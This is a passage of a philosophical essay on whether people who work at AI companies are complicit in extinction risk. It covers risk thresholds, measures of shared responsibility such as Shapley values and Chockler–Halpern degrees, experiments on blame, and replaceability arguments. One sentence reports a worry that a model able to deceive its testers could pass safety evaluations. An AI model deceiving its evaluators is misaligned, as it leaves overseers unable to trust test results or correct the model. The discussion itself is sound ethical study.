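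Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, seems to have been less sure. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes the writer Pearl Buck's 1959 report that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, and Bethe thought Buck had misunderstood Compton altogether.

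If Bethe was right, the physicists had a theory that ruled the disaster out, so Trinity is a poor example of people gambling with the planet. The AI companies look worse by contrast, because nobody has such a theory for superintelligence and some of the people building towards it put the danger far above Compton's limit. Häggström thinks the risk is at least 10% and that developers should have to show that it is small before they release a model. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction in return for advanced AI, partly because AI might prevent other disasters. That is almost 7,000 times the limit Buck attributed to Compton.

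A 2% limit also allows more total risk when it applies to each of a series of releases than when it applies to a single test. If each new model carried an independent 2% chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be about 49% (0.98^35). Real releases aren't independent, because a model behaving well is some evidence that a similar successor will too.

AI companies can test a model, release it to a few users and withdraw it if something goes wrong. The Trinity physicists couldn't set off a small part of the bomb to see whether it would ignite the atmosphere. Häggström doubts that testing helps much with the most dangerous models, since a model that can deceive its testers may pass, and the testing itself exposes staff to the model. He concludes that building ever more powerful models without meaningful guarantees is morally impermissible. If that is correct, people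 can be complicit in a wrong even if no catastrophe occurs.

### Surgery for a fatal condition

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, because everyone now alive will die without some great advance in medicine. To use invented numbers, if someone expects to live another 40 years and medicine developed by a superintelligence would extend that to 400, going ahead increases their expected years of life as long as the chance of dying in the attempt is below 90%. Bostrom's models also account for safety progress, the quality of the extra years and people's preference for benefits that come soon, and in these models high risks are still often worth taking.

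The argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is narrower than a general licence to build. In the online version, Bostrom warns that it leaves out important factors, including the perspective of someone who aims to minimise the risk of extinction. In his reply, *full speed ahead*, Häggström calls this sort of case for speed abhorrent in present circumstances.

If Bostrom's calculations of expected benefit are right and nothing else matters, an engineer at a frontier company isn't complicit in any wrong and is more like a nurse assisting at a necessary operation. But surgeons ask patients for consent, and some patients refuse. A frontier company's decision exposes everyone to the risk at once, even though a healthy 20-year-old has more to lose than a dying 80-year-old. The expected benefits may show that companies aren't doing more harm than good, but they don't address the complaint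 that the companies never asked for consent.

### A company that lowers the total risk

Some developers defend themselves by saying that the world is safer with them in it, since rivals would build dangerous AI anyway. Suppose the chance of catastrophe would be 12% without a certain company. Its models add 3 percentage points, but its safety research and influence on other developers subtract 5, leaving 10%. A second company's models also add 3 points to the same 12%, but it does nothing to make anyone else safer, so the chance rises to 15%.

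A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, condemns the second company and judges the first much less harshly. The first company may still be at fault, because if it could do the same safety work without releasing its own models, the total would be 7%. If it couldn't, a consequentialist who judges by expected results would conclude that the company has done nothing wrong and that its staff therefore have no wrong to be complicit in.

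To a rights theorist, the company exposes people to a 3-point risk of its own making without their permission. Robert Nozick held that people may not infringe rights even to reduce the total number of infringements, though he left open an exception for averting "catastrophic moral horror". Human extinction would surely qualify. McCarthy could also approve of the company, because preventing a catastrophe is a far better reason than wanting toast. It also helps that the company isn't sacrificing some people to save others, since everyone's own risk falls from 12% to 10%. The company is a little like a doctor who gives an unconscious patient a dangerous drug that improves their chances, except that the company could ask the public for permission.

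Even if the exception applies, many rights theorists would say the company does a pro tanto wrong, meaning its conduct is wrong in one respect but may be right overall. Its staff would then be complicit in something that needs a justification and may well have one. The company might also owe the public an explanation and a say in what it does next.

This assumes that the company lowers the total risk, and the industry's history gives some reason for doubt. In Häggström's account, distrust of DeepMind helped lead to the founding of OpenAI, and distrust of OpenAI led to Anthropic and xAI. Each new company could sincerely expect to be the careful one while together they sped up the race. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) raises the more basic worry that careful development may reduce the danger less than developers hope if the danger comes from general intelligence itself rather than from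 mistakes in building it.

### If the extinction scenarios are wrong

Many critics think warnings of extinction are mistaken, or that they distract from harm AI already does. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) discusses the second argument. If the danger isn't real, the companies are not exposing anyone to a risk of extinction, and the charge of complicity in doing so fails. Insiders who believe in the danger would then be like someone who pulls the trigger of a gun they wrongly believe to be loaded. That person endangers nobody, but has shown that they were willing to. On Zimmerman's view, such insiders may be as blameworthy as if the danger were real, unless they had a good reason for their work, such as a sincere belief that it makes everyone safer.

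Other sceptics, including some readers who commented on Newport's article, suspect that companies encourage these fears to make their products seem revolutionary, or to win regulation that would shut out smaller rivals. If executives spread warnings they don't believe, the wrong is deception, and the people complicit in it are those who help spread the warnings rather than those who train the models. But marketing can't fully explain the fears, since Newport was writing about Jacob Coxon, an engineer who had just resigned from Anthropic over the danger.

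Newport, a computer scientist, doubts that agents built on today's language models could become superintelligent on their own, but still calls the companies reckless because they give hacking tools to agents that run for days without supervision. Such agents had already carried out attacks that summer. An engineer who gave those agents their tools could be complicit in a break-in even if AI could never kill everyone.

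## Measuring one person's share in a joint outcome

If 2,000 people help a company do something wrong, each person's share of the responsibility can differ widely depending on how it is measured. The simplest method divides the outcome equally among everyone who contributed. Another uses a person's marginal contribution, the difference between what happens if that person acts and what happens if they don't. Computer scientists and game theorists have added two more measures. The degree of responsibility reflects how close a person came to being pivotal (able to change the outcome alone). The Shapley value averages a person's marginal contributions over every order in which the group could have come together.

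### Parfit's miners

Equal division can be a bad guide to action, even though it seems fair. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, calls it the "share-of-the-total" view and tests it on rescue missions. Rising floodwater has trapped 100 miners, and it takes four people on a platform to bring them up. In the Second Rescue Mission, only four people can get there, and one of them could instead go elsewhere and save 50 other people alone. Under equal division, each rescuer on the platform counts as saving 25 lives. A rescuer who followed this view would therefore leave to save the 50, and all 100 miners would drown.

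The First Rescue Mission has one more rescuer than necessary. If all five go to the platform, equal division credits each with 20 lives (100/5). But the other four would have saved all 100 people anyway, so the fifth saves no additional lives by joining and would do better to save even ten people somewhere else.

Marginal contribution gives the right answer in both cases, 100 lives for the fourth rescuer and none for the fifth. Likewise, an engineer whose refusal would stop a dangerous launch makes a difference as large as the whole launch, while one who could easily be replaced makes little or no difference. How easily AI companies can replace people is a separate, factual question.

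Marginal contributions don't add up to the total, though. The blog post *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* gives the example of a debater who wins by two judges to one. The win required the debater and both judges in the majority, so each of the three made the whole difference. The opposite happens when a group does more than enough to cause an outcome. In the stabbing that Lawson describes, any two of the three wounds would have killed the victim, so each attacker's marginal contribution to the death is zero. Parfit held that an act that makes no difference on its own can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm.

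### Votes and changes of mind

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a measure that gives each attacker some responsibility. They ask how many other people's choices would have to change before this person became pivotal. If the smallest such number is *k*, the person's degree of responsibility is

1/(*k* + 1).

Suppose a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0. No single voter could have changed the result, but if five had voted the other way, the count would have been 6 to 5, and any one of the six remaining supporters could have reversed it. So *k* is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate instead wins by 6 to 5, each of the six supporters could have reversed the result alone, so *k* is 0 and each has a degree of 1. The five opponents have a degree of 0 because they did not help cause the victory. In a vote of 1,001 to 0, each voter's degree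 is 1/501.

The 11 voters' degrees add up to 11/6 and the six voters' to 6, so the degrees are not shares of a whole, which would add up to 1. Halpern warns in a later paper, *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), that they also don't behave like probabilities, although they always lie between 0 and 1.

Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility that person should expect, given what they know before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, knowing that only one rifle holds live bullets but not which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. Distinguishing blame from responsibility might also help in judging researchers whose methods a company never uses. If ten researchers develop ten methods, knowing that one method will make the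 model dangerous but not which, each has a degree of blame of 1/10 at the start, however the work turns out. Their degrees of responsibility still depend on which method proves dangerous.

The measure also depends on which alternatives the analyst considers. In another of their examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1 if the analyst may imagine Billy missing, but 1/2 if Billy's aim is too good to reasonably suppose that. A company that causes a disaster a month before a rival would have caused the same one is in Suzy's position. Its degree of responsibility might be 1 or 1/2, depending on whether the analyst can reasonably imagine the rival's model failing.

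### A launch that needs two approvals

Suppose a company can launch a model only if the chief executive and at least one of two deputies approve. In this case, all three approve. Real approval procedures are more complicated, but this one is simple enough to work through by hand.

If the chief executive had refused, there would have been no launch, so *k* is 0 and the chief executive's degree of responsibility is 1. Neither deputy could have stopped the launch alone, but each would have become pivotal if the other had refused. That is one change, so *k* is 1 and each deputy's degree of responsibility is 1/2.

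Each person's Shapley value, or share of the launch, is the fraction of possible approval orders in which that person's approval completes the requirement. The three people can approve in six different orders. In two of them the chief executive goes first, and whichever deputy comes next completes the requirement. In the other four a deputy goes first, and the chief executive's approval completes the requirement, whether it comes second or third. The chief executive therefore gets 4/6, or 2/3, and each deputy gets 1/6.

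| Measure | Chief executive | Each deputy | Total for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Marginal contribution | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Chockler and Halpern | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1 |

The Shapley values add up to 1 because exactly one person completes the approval in each order, so averaging over the orders divides up a single launch. Chockler and Halpern assess each person's responsibility separately, so their values need not add up to 1. The marginal contributions add up to 1 here only by coincidence. If the company had one deputy, both people would be pivotal and the total would be 2.

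The case for dividing blame by the Shapley value rests on a proof. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) proposes three conditions for dividing a group's blame. The shares should add up to the group's total (efficiency). People's names should make no difference (symmetry). Someone who contributes more to the blame of every group in one scenario than in another should get more blame in the first (strong monotonicity). The economist H. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value meets all three. But anyone who doubts that blame has a total to divide will reject efficiency, and without efficiency the proof no longer singles out the Shapley value. As *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) explains, Lloyd Shapley devised the value to divide a financial surplus among the people who had produced it. If one producer takes more of a fixed surplus, the others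 get less, but it isn't obvious that more blame for one person means less for the others.

*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) points out that the Chockler–Halpern degree is meant for comparing people across situations, whereas the Shapley value ranks people within one. Suppose the company appoints a third deputy, who also approves, and approval still requires the chief executive and any one deputy. The chief executive's degree of responsibility stays at 1. Their Shapley value rises from 2/3 to 3/4, even though they have acted just as before, because they now complete the approval in three-quarters of the possible orders.

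Parfit's objection also applies to the Shapley value. In the Second Rescue Mission all four rescuers are equally necessary, so by symmetry each is credited with 25 lives, the same figure that would have led the fourth rescuer to go elsewhere. The Shapley value is therefore a poor way to decide whether to join, though it may be a reasonable way to divide credit afterwards.

### An expected-harm calculation

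The measures come apart on a larger scale when the harm is a small chance of an enormous disaster. Every input in this example is an assumption, chosen to make the arithmetic easy:

- A company adds one percentage point to the chance that all eight billion people die.
- 2,000 people contribute to its work, all equally.
- If one of them refused, only 5 per cent of that person's effect would disappear, because substitutes would supply the rest.

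One per cent of eight billion is 80 million expected deaths. Dividing these equally among the 2,000 contributors gives 40,000 each. The Shapley value is also 40,000 each, because the contributors are interchangeable. The marginal figure is 5 per cent of 40,000, or 2,000 expected deaths.

"Expected" deaths are the number of possible deaths multiplied by their probability. In this example either everyone dies or nobody does, so the figure of 2,000 doesn't predict that 2,000 people will die. It is equivalent to raising each living person's chance of death by 1 in 4 million, whereas equal division makes the increase 1 in 200,000. Smith considers a rule that would give people a right only against risks above 1 in 500,000. A rule like that would forbid the work under equal division but permit it under the expected-deaths measure.

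The marginal figures for all 2,000 people add up to only 4 million expected deaths, so 76 million of the 80 million are not attributed to anyone. But if all 2,000 people refused together and the company couldn't replace them, all 80 million expected deaths would be avoided. This is the problem of many hands again, and the kind of case for which Parfit wanted to judge sets of acts as well as single ones. An engineer deciding alone whether to resign has a reason to consider the marginal figure of 2,000 expected deaths, whereas a group deciding whether to strike should consider the total.

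These figures depend on the estimated change in risk. If the company adds a hundredth of a percentage point instead of a whole one, they fall to 400 and 20. Some developers believe their company lowers the total risk. If it lowered the risk from 12% to 10%, it would prevent 160 million expected deaths, and equal division would credit each of its 2,000 staff with saving 80,000 people. No method of division can settle the main dispute, which is whether the company makes the world safer or more dangerous. Researchers are still refining the methods for settings where outcomes depend on chance. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, assigns responsibility to individuals in such settings, whereas earlier Shapley-based work had assumed that nothing was random.

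### Braham and van Hees's conditions

It helps to establish who is responsible for an outcome before measuring each person's share. Braham and van Hees hold a person responsible for an outcome if the person chose autonomously, their conduct was a cause of it, and they had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise.

They borrow a test for the causal condition from legal theory, called NESS: something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. In their example, three walkers lift a fallen tree trunk off an injured jogger, though any two of them could have done it. No single walker was needed, but each was a necessary member of a pair strong enough to lift the trunk, so all three caused the rescue. Both deputies in the launch example also pass the test, because either one together with the chief executive would have been enough.

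The third condition requires only that a person could have avoided being a cause of the outcome, even if they could not have prevented it. If two snipers shoot a victim at the same moment, and either shot would have killed, each can say that the victim would have died anyway. Braham and van Hees reply that each could still have avoided being a cause of the death. The same reply applies to a deputy who says "the launch would have gone ahead without me."

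The alternative must be reasonable, however. Braham and van Hees don't hold a driver responsible for a bank robbery if a carjacker took the getaway car by threatening the driver's life. On their account, every herder whose cattle helped to ruin a common pasture is responsible if they could reasonably have kept a smaller herd, but not if this would have left their family to starve. An engineer with savings and other job offers can reasonably be expected to refuse dangerous work, but it is harder to expect this of one who would lose the right to live in the country by refusing.

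The verdict also depends on which of a person's choices are examined. Someone who votes against a committee's decision didn't cause it by voting, but may still have helped cause it by joining the committee, if the committee could not have met without them. A director who opposes a release might be in the same position.

Beckers (2019), in *Formalizing the Causal Conditions for Moral Responsibility*, accepts most of Braham and van Hees's account but considers their causal test too crude. If one sniper's bullet arrives after the other has already killed the victim, the test would count both snipers as causes of the death, although the slower one only attempted murder. The test also has difficulty with cases where a back-up is certain to act. In Beckers's example, Jones gives a patient a fatal injection, and Smith, hidden behind a curtain, would have shot the patient if Jones had not. Because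 the patient dies whatever Jones does, no choice by Jones is necessary for the death, and Jones seems not to have caused it. Beckers avoids this result by tracing the actual steps from the injection to the allergic reaction to the death. Braham and van Hees believe their theory can handle such cases. The dispute matters for AI companies because the defence that "a rival would have built it anyway" puts the rival in Smith's position, and on Beckers's version the company would still have caused what its own model did.

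Braham and van Hees say that a person who meets the conditions bears some responsibility, but not how much. *Voids or Fragmentation* also shows why one number for the whole outcome could mislead. In its example, an economics department is choosing between Ben and Alice, who work on social choice theory, and Charlie, who does not. The vote is a three-way tie, which the chair breaks in favour of Ben. The member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for the department's hiring a social choice theorist, but not for its hiring a man. Similarly, an engineer who taught a model to find software flaws might be responsible for its skill at hacking, but not for its release to the public before anyone had tested it.

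### Whether blame is a fixed total

Equal division would let a company reduce each employee's blame by hiring more people. If the company in the expected-harm example hired another 2,000 people to share the same work, each person's figure would halve to 20,000, although none of the original staff had behaved any better.

Michael Zimmerman argued in the 1980s that one person's responsibility need not shrink when more people are involved, because responsibility isn't a fixed total to be divided among them. Alex Kaiserman, another philosopher, agrees but adds that how the causes combine does matter. If two assassins shoot a victim at the same moment and either bullet would have been enough to kill, each is as responsible as if they had acted alone. If it took both bullets to kill the victim, each assassin only partly caused the death and is less responsible for it. Each assassin's responsibility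 would be reduced just as much if the other bullet had come from a gun that fell off a shelf and went off by itself, so the reduction doesn't depend on the other assassin's guilt.

Chockler and Halpern's formula gives the opposite results. It assigns each assassin 1/2 when either bullet would have been enough, and 1 when both were needed. Kaiserman suspects that their voting examples appeal to the picture that Zimmerman attacked. Responsibility seems more diffuse in an 11–0 vote than in a 6–5 vote. But it also seems more diffuse when a motion passes 100–99 than when a single voter carries it 1–0, and the formula gives every supporter 1 in both of those cases. If responsibility seems more diffuse because more people are involved, the formula doesn't capture that.

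Kaiserman's view would make most people at an AI company only partly responsible, because a model needs data, code, chips and money together. How much each person contributed would then matter, and Kaiserman thinks contribution comes in degrees even though causation doesn't. *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* (Baron, Beebee and colleagues, 2025) explains the distinction with people surrounding a tree. No one person surrounds it, so it makes no sense to say Alice surrounded it more than Bob, but she may have contributed more to surrounding it.

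Baron and colleagues doubt that even contribution comes in degrees, partly because the proposed measures disagree so much. Kaiserman's measure compares how close each cause came to being enough to produce the effect, while others compare how necessary each cause was. When lightning starts a forest fire, the oxygen is more necessary, since nothing burns without it, but the lightning comes closer to being enough. Investors' money is rather like the oxygen, because the model could not exist without it, yet money alone doesn't make a reckless release likely. The chief executive's order to release the model is more like the lightning. The two kinds of measure could therefore rank investors and executives in opposite orders.

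Baron and colleagues would grade effects rather than causes. Three people each pour ten litres of poison into a lake. All of the first person's poison stays in the water, all of the second's evaporates, and one drop of the third's remains. The first person is more to blame than the third for polluting the lake, and the fact that they caused more pollution is enough to explain why. This works well for harm that comes in amounts. Extinction doesn't come in amounts, since nobody can cause a tenth of it, but the risk of extinction might. One could ask how many percentage points of risk a person added, though the answer would again depend on what others were doing.

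A fixed total makes more sense for legal damages than for blame, because the payments to a victim normally have to add up to the loss. If a court had to divide damages among three executives, the Shapley value would be a reasonable starting point. But an executive who pays a third of the damages may deserve more than a third of the blame.

### Blame in a counting game

*Spreading the blame* (Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2010) tested whether people follow any of these measures when they blame members of a team. Each of the 69 participants played a game with three computer players. In each of ten rounds, everyone had 12 seconds to count the triangles in a complicated diagram. The participants then learned whether the team had won and how far off each player had been, and rated each player's responsibility from 0 to 10.

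Gerstenberg and Lagnado assigned each participant to one of three rules. Under the first, the team lost if its members' errors added up to more than 6. Under the second, it lost if anyone's error was more than 2. Under the third, it won if at least one player got the answer exactly right. The researchers compared the ratings with three theories: that people match responsibility to the size of each player's error, that they hold only pivotal players responsible, and that they follow Chockler and Halpern's formula.

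The theories differ sharply for a round that a team lost under the second rule:

| Player | Error | Matching the error | Only if pivotal | Chockler and Halpern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Toby | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Mark | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Kathy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

John and Toby each made an error large enough to lose the round on its own, so neither was pivotal. Under the second theory, nobody is responsible for the loss, which is the same excuse the attackers gave, on a smaller scale.

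Chockler and Halpern's formula predicted the ratings best. Its median correlation with a participant's ratings was 0.61, compared with 0.46 for the pivotal theory and 0.42 for matching. It fit best for 52 of the 69 participants, and matching fit best for the other 17. The ratings also rose with the size of a player's error in ways the formula doesn't predict, so many people probably combined the formula's idea with matching.

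In three later experiments, reported in *Finding fault*, Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012) found that blame also depends on how teammates' tasks fit together. They compared complements, teammates who both had to succeed, with substitutes, where one success was enough. A player who failed got more blame for the team's loss if a complement had succeeded than if a substitute had. This makes sense because a complement's success is wasted when the other player fails. The finding suggests that people might blame a safety tester more if everyone else whose work depended on the test had done their part.

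These modest findings come from games with small stakes, and they show how people assign responsibility, which may differ from how they should. Still, they are evidence against the claim that ordinary morality excuses people who make no difference, because participants held players responsible even when no single player could have changed the result.

### Share and fault

Robert McDonald, a candidate for the city council in Walton, Kentucky, tied with an opponent on 669 votes each. Lagnado and Gerstenberg report in *A Difference-Making Framework for Intuitive Judgments of Responsibility* that his wife rang him ten minutes before the polls closed to say she hadn't had time to vote, and he told her not to bother. Her vote would have won him the seat, so her marginal contribution to the tie was as large as it could be. But she worked nights and was training as a nurse, and he did not blame her.

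Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave people's intentions and the other options they had out of their definitions, and acknowledge that moral judgement needs both. They write that Harry Truman was certainly in part responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that deciding whether he acted wrongly also requires considering what else he could have done and what would have followed.

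*The dice are cast* (Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Kareev, 2010) reports another experiment, on how much intentions matter. Participants judged players who each paid for one of three dice, with different prices and odds, and whose team won if the rolls added up to enough. A player could buy a good die and roll badly, or buy a poor one and get lucky. Both the choice of die and the roll affected the ratings, but more participants relied on the choice than on the roll.

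*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) notes that the Shapley value, one measure of each person's share, may give the most blame to whoever contributes most to a task, which can conflict with people's intuitions about working together. An engineer who did half the work on a model in good faith could get more of the blame than a colleague who did little of the work but hid a warning.

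Better arithmetic won't fix this, as the two deputies in the launch example show. Suppose one had read a report that the model helped testers plan an attack, and approved the launch to protect a bonus, while the other had asked for the same report and received a forged one. All four measures give them the same number, as the symmetry condition requires, because their approvals played the same part in the launch.

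## Replaceability: whether it matters that someone else would do the job

An engineer who refuses to help train a dangerous model may find that the company has hired someone else within a month. Politicians have defended arms sales on similar grounds. Tony Blair in 2002 and Boris Johnson in 2016 both argued that if Britain stopped its arms industry from operating, someone else would supply the weapons, according to Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*. Set out in full, the engineer's excuse has four steps:

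1. If I refuse this work, someone else will do it just as well and just as soon.
2. My refusal would therefore change nothing.
3. If my refusal would change nothing, I harm nobody by doing the work.
4. If I harm nobody, I am not to blame.

People who argue that someone else would do the job usually leave the rest of the argument unspoken, so it is easy to confuse three claims: that refusing changes nothing, that the work does no harm, and that the worker is blameless. The first may be false, because the substitute may be slower or less skilled. Even if it is true, the work might still do harm. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), gives the example of shooting someone just before a hitman does. The victim would have died anyway, but the person who fired first still killed them. People can also deserve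 blame without harming anyone, as when someone plays Russian roulette on a sleeping person and the chamber is empty.

### George the chemist

Bernard Williams gave philosophers their standard case of replaceability in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George has a doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague points out that if George refuses, the laboratory will carry on and the job will go to a chemist with no such scruples, who will probably push the research along faster.

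A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much they add to everyone's wellbeing, would tell George to take the job, since his family would gain and the weapons would be developed more slowly. Williams didn't dispute the forecast, but he thought this was the wrong answer. He held that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what others do if we stand aside. In his view, requiring George to drop his deepest convictions whenever other people's plans make that useful is an attack on George's integrity.

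George's refusal would make things worse, while the engineer's would make no difference. So if George may refuse, the engineer surely may too. But it doesn't follow that either must refuse, or that George would deserve blame for taking a job that feeds his children and slows the research.

MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, agrees with Williams about George but thinks few real careers are like his, because many people have no deep commitment against the job on offer and others have one that rests on a mistake. A climate campaigner may loathe oil companies because they damage the climate, but if working for one and donating the salary would reduce that damage, the campaigner's deeper commitment favours taking the job. Friedrich Engels hated working for a capitalist firm but did it to support Karl Marx's research, and MacAskill thinks this showed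 more integrity than refusing would have.

An engineer who fears AI but joins an AI company to make it safer could compare themselves to Engels, who opposed capitalism but worked at a cotton firm to support Marx. The comparison is only as strong as the engineer's reasons for thinking the job makes the company safer.

### The argument for taking a harmful job

MacAskill's main use of replaceability starts with Sophie, who could work as a doctor for a charity in a poor country and save ten lives a week. If she turned the job down, a slightly less efficient doctor would take it and save nine, so the difference she makes is one life a week. She would probably make a much larger difference by taking a highly paid job and giving most of her salary away, because whoever would otherwise have had that job would have given away little.

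The same reasoning can apply to jobs that do harm. If Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company, she adds no more to its emissions than her replacement would have, and her donations help people, so nobody ends up worse off. MacAskill compares this with another of Williams's cases, in which Jim can save 19 captives by killing one who would have died anyway. Williams himself thought that Jim should probably do it.

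MacAskill requires that Sophie do no more harm than her replacement would have done, or that the harm be an unintended side effect of a much greater good. By speculating on wheat, a financial trader changes who gets hurt, even if the total harm stays the same, and so needs a stronger justification than the petrochemical engineer. MacAskill rules out jobs such as hitman and concentration camp guard altogether.

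MacAskill's real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately ran his factories less efficiently than someone else would have, so he is an awkward model for most capabilities researchers, who are trying to do the work better than anyone else could. Under MacAskill's conditions, a researcher who is better than the replacement at making models powerful, and no more careful, does more harm than the replacement would have and must show a much larger benefit to justify it.

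80,000 Hours, which MacAskill co-founded, has since retreated from the argument. In 2015 it apologised for having sometimes suggested that a worker's direct impact is typically near zero, and for using this as a partial defence of harmful jobs. Replaceability implies that a person's real effect is smaller than it looks, but not how much smaller. If a job does a great deal of harm, even half of that harm can still be large. The organisation also pointed out that harmful work can damage a person's character and encourage others to do the same.

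### Bandits, triggers and helping

Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) separates the excuse that someone else would do the job from the excuse that one person's part is too small to matter. To test the second, Glover imagines 100 bandits who raid a village, each stealing one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit takes one bean from each of the 100 bowls. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has done anything that any one villager would notice. Glover concludes that harms too small to notice must still count as fractions of the whole harm, because otherwise the bandits could leave the village hungry without any of them doing wrong.

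This doesn't answer the excuse that someone else would do it. If a reserve bandit would replace anyone who dropped out, dropping out would leave the villagers no better fed. Glover therefore looked to side effects. Refusing may make it easier for others to refuse, and joining helps to make the activity seem normal. He was unconvinced by the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's resolve that lies might come into the world, but not through him. To someone who cares mainly about outcomes, that resolve can seem to put one's own moral purity ahead of the people who get hurt.

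Shelly Kagan replies in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) that an act can have a significant expected effect even if it will probably change nothing. If a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25, only one purchase in 25 triggers another order. A shopper who doesn't know which purchase that is should expect to cause, on average, one chicken's worth of harm. Resignations could work similarly. Suppose a company can absorb most departures, but every 20th one forces it to postpone a training run by 20 weeks. An engineer who doesn't know how many colleagues are about to leave should expect their departure to delay the run by one week on average, even though it will probably make no difference.

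Julia Nefsky answered Kagan in the same year, in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm*. She denied that every such case must contain a trigger, and Kagan's averaging does not apply where there is none. In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), she proposed that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it, as long as the outcome might still fail to occur for lack of enough acts of that kind.

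On Nefsky's account, a resignation can help to slow a company down while it is still open whether enough people will leave. By the same test, an engineer seems to help a dangerous project along if the project could still fail for lack of engineers. The excuse that someone else would do the job therefore depends a good deal on how many people really are ready to take it. If a thousand equally able people are, the project couldn't fail for lack of engineers, and the excuse is much stronger.

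### What an economist would ask

Economists estimate how replaceable people are with elasticities, as Effective Altruism Concepts notes. An elasticity measures how strongly one quantity responds to another. When someone leaves an occupation for good, the shortage pushes pay up slightly. Higher pay attracts some new workers and also leads employers to hire fewer. In the textbook model of supply and demand, total employment in the occupation falls by this fraction of a worker:

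*d*/(*d* + *s*)

When pay rises by 1%, the supply of workers grows by *s* percent and the number employers want falls by *d* percent. To use invented figures, a common role might have *s* = 4.5 and *d* = 0.5, so one person leaving reduces the number employed by only a tenth of a worker. Senior researchers take years to train, so their *s* might be 0.25. With the same *d*, one departure reduces the number employed by two-thirds of a worker. But if AI companies would pay almost anything for such people, *d* might be as low as 0.05, and the reduction would be a sixth of a worker.

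The formula counts people and assumes they would all do the job equally well. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) gives reasons to doubt this at AI companies. Hiring is imperfect, but an offer is some evidence that the person would do the job better than the next candidate, and so do more harm if the job is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that these companies are short of talent, in which case hiring one more skilled person increases the amount of work done.

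Jäger and Heining's *How Substitutable Are Workers?* provides direct evidence that firms struggle to replace people. It uses German administrative records to study 34,000 unexpected deaths of workers. After a death, the remaining employees' wages rose on average, and they became more likely to stay. Their pay should not have changed if firms could hire an equally good substitute at the going rate. Wages rose for colleagues in the same occupation as the dead worker, but fell for those in other occupations if the worker had been highly skilled or specialised. Jäger and Heining conclude that replacing workers is costly, and costs more where skills are specialised and the labour market is thin. Both conditions describe senior AI research jobs fairly well, although the study covers German firms in general.

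The economist would also ask what the replacement would have done otherwise. *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012), a thesis by Benjamin Todd, the other founder of 80,000 Hours, criticises the simple picture of one person taking another's place. The replacement usually leaves a job too, which somebody else has to fill, and so on down a chain. If an engineer refuses a job at an AI company and the company hires someone who was designing advertisements, the world loses very little safety work. If the company hires a university's best alignment researcher instead, the refusal does harm that the engineer may never hear about.

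Perhaps 30 researchers are able to rescue a very large training run when it goes wrong. If one of them leaves, the company's next run may slip by weeks and the company may have to settle for someone less able. The claim that someone else would do the job just as well is therefore false for this researcher, unless they join a rival, in which case the industry as a whole loses nothing. The claim is close to true for a customer-support employee, whom the company can quickly replace with someone about as good. But that employee's work added very little danger to begin with, so the excuse is most accurate for the people who bear the least responsibility.

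### When the replacement is an AI system

AI systems now write most of the code at the leading companies, which changes these estimates. When a programmer refuses a routine task, the substitute may no longer be a person, because a colleague can give the task to a model. There is no vacancy to fill and hardly any delay, so ordinary programmers can say that the work would get done without them more truthfully than they could a few years ago. The 80,000 Hours review had its last major update in August 2024, before this change, and its point about talent shortages probably applies to fewer jobs now.

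The change may instead make people harder to replace if they decide what the AI systems should try and judge the results. Being 10% better than the next person at choosing experiments used to raise someone's own output by about 10%, but if they now direct 100 agents, the gain applies to the work of all 100. This advantage would last only until models choose experiments as well as people do.

Human substitutes can also have second thoughts and resign, warn the board or talk to a journalist. An AI model may refuse some requests too, but the company that trains it can try to change what it refuses. If an engineer quits and AI agents take over the work, the company may therefore lose one of the people able to object. That is a reason to stay, though a weak one for engineers who know they would never object.

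Some people who say that someone else would do their job helped to make that true. An engineer who spent three years automating AI research helped to make it less dependent on people, and cannot treat that change as something they had no part in. If the engineer's refusal would change nothing today, an inquiry into blame can look at the earlier years, when refusing might have made a difference.

### Mice, donations and markets

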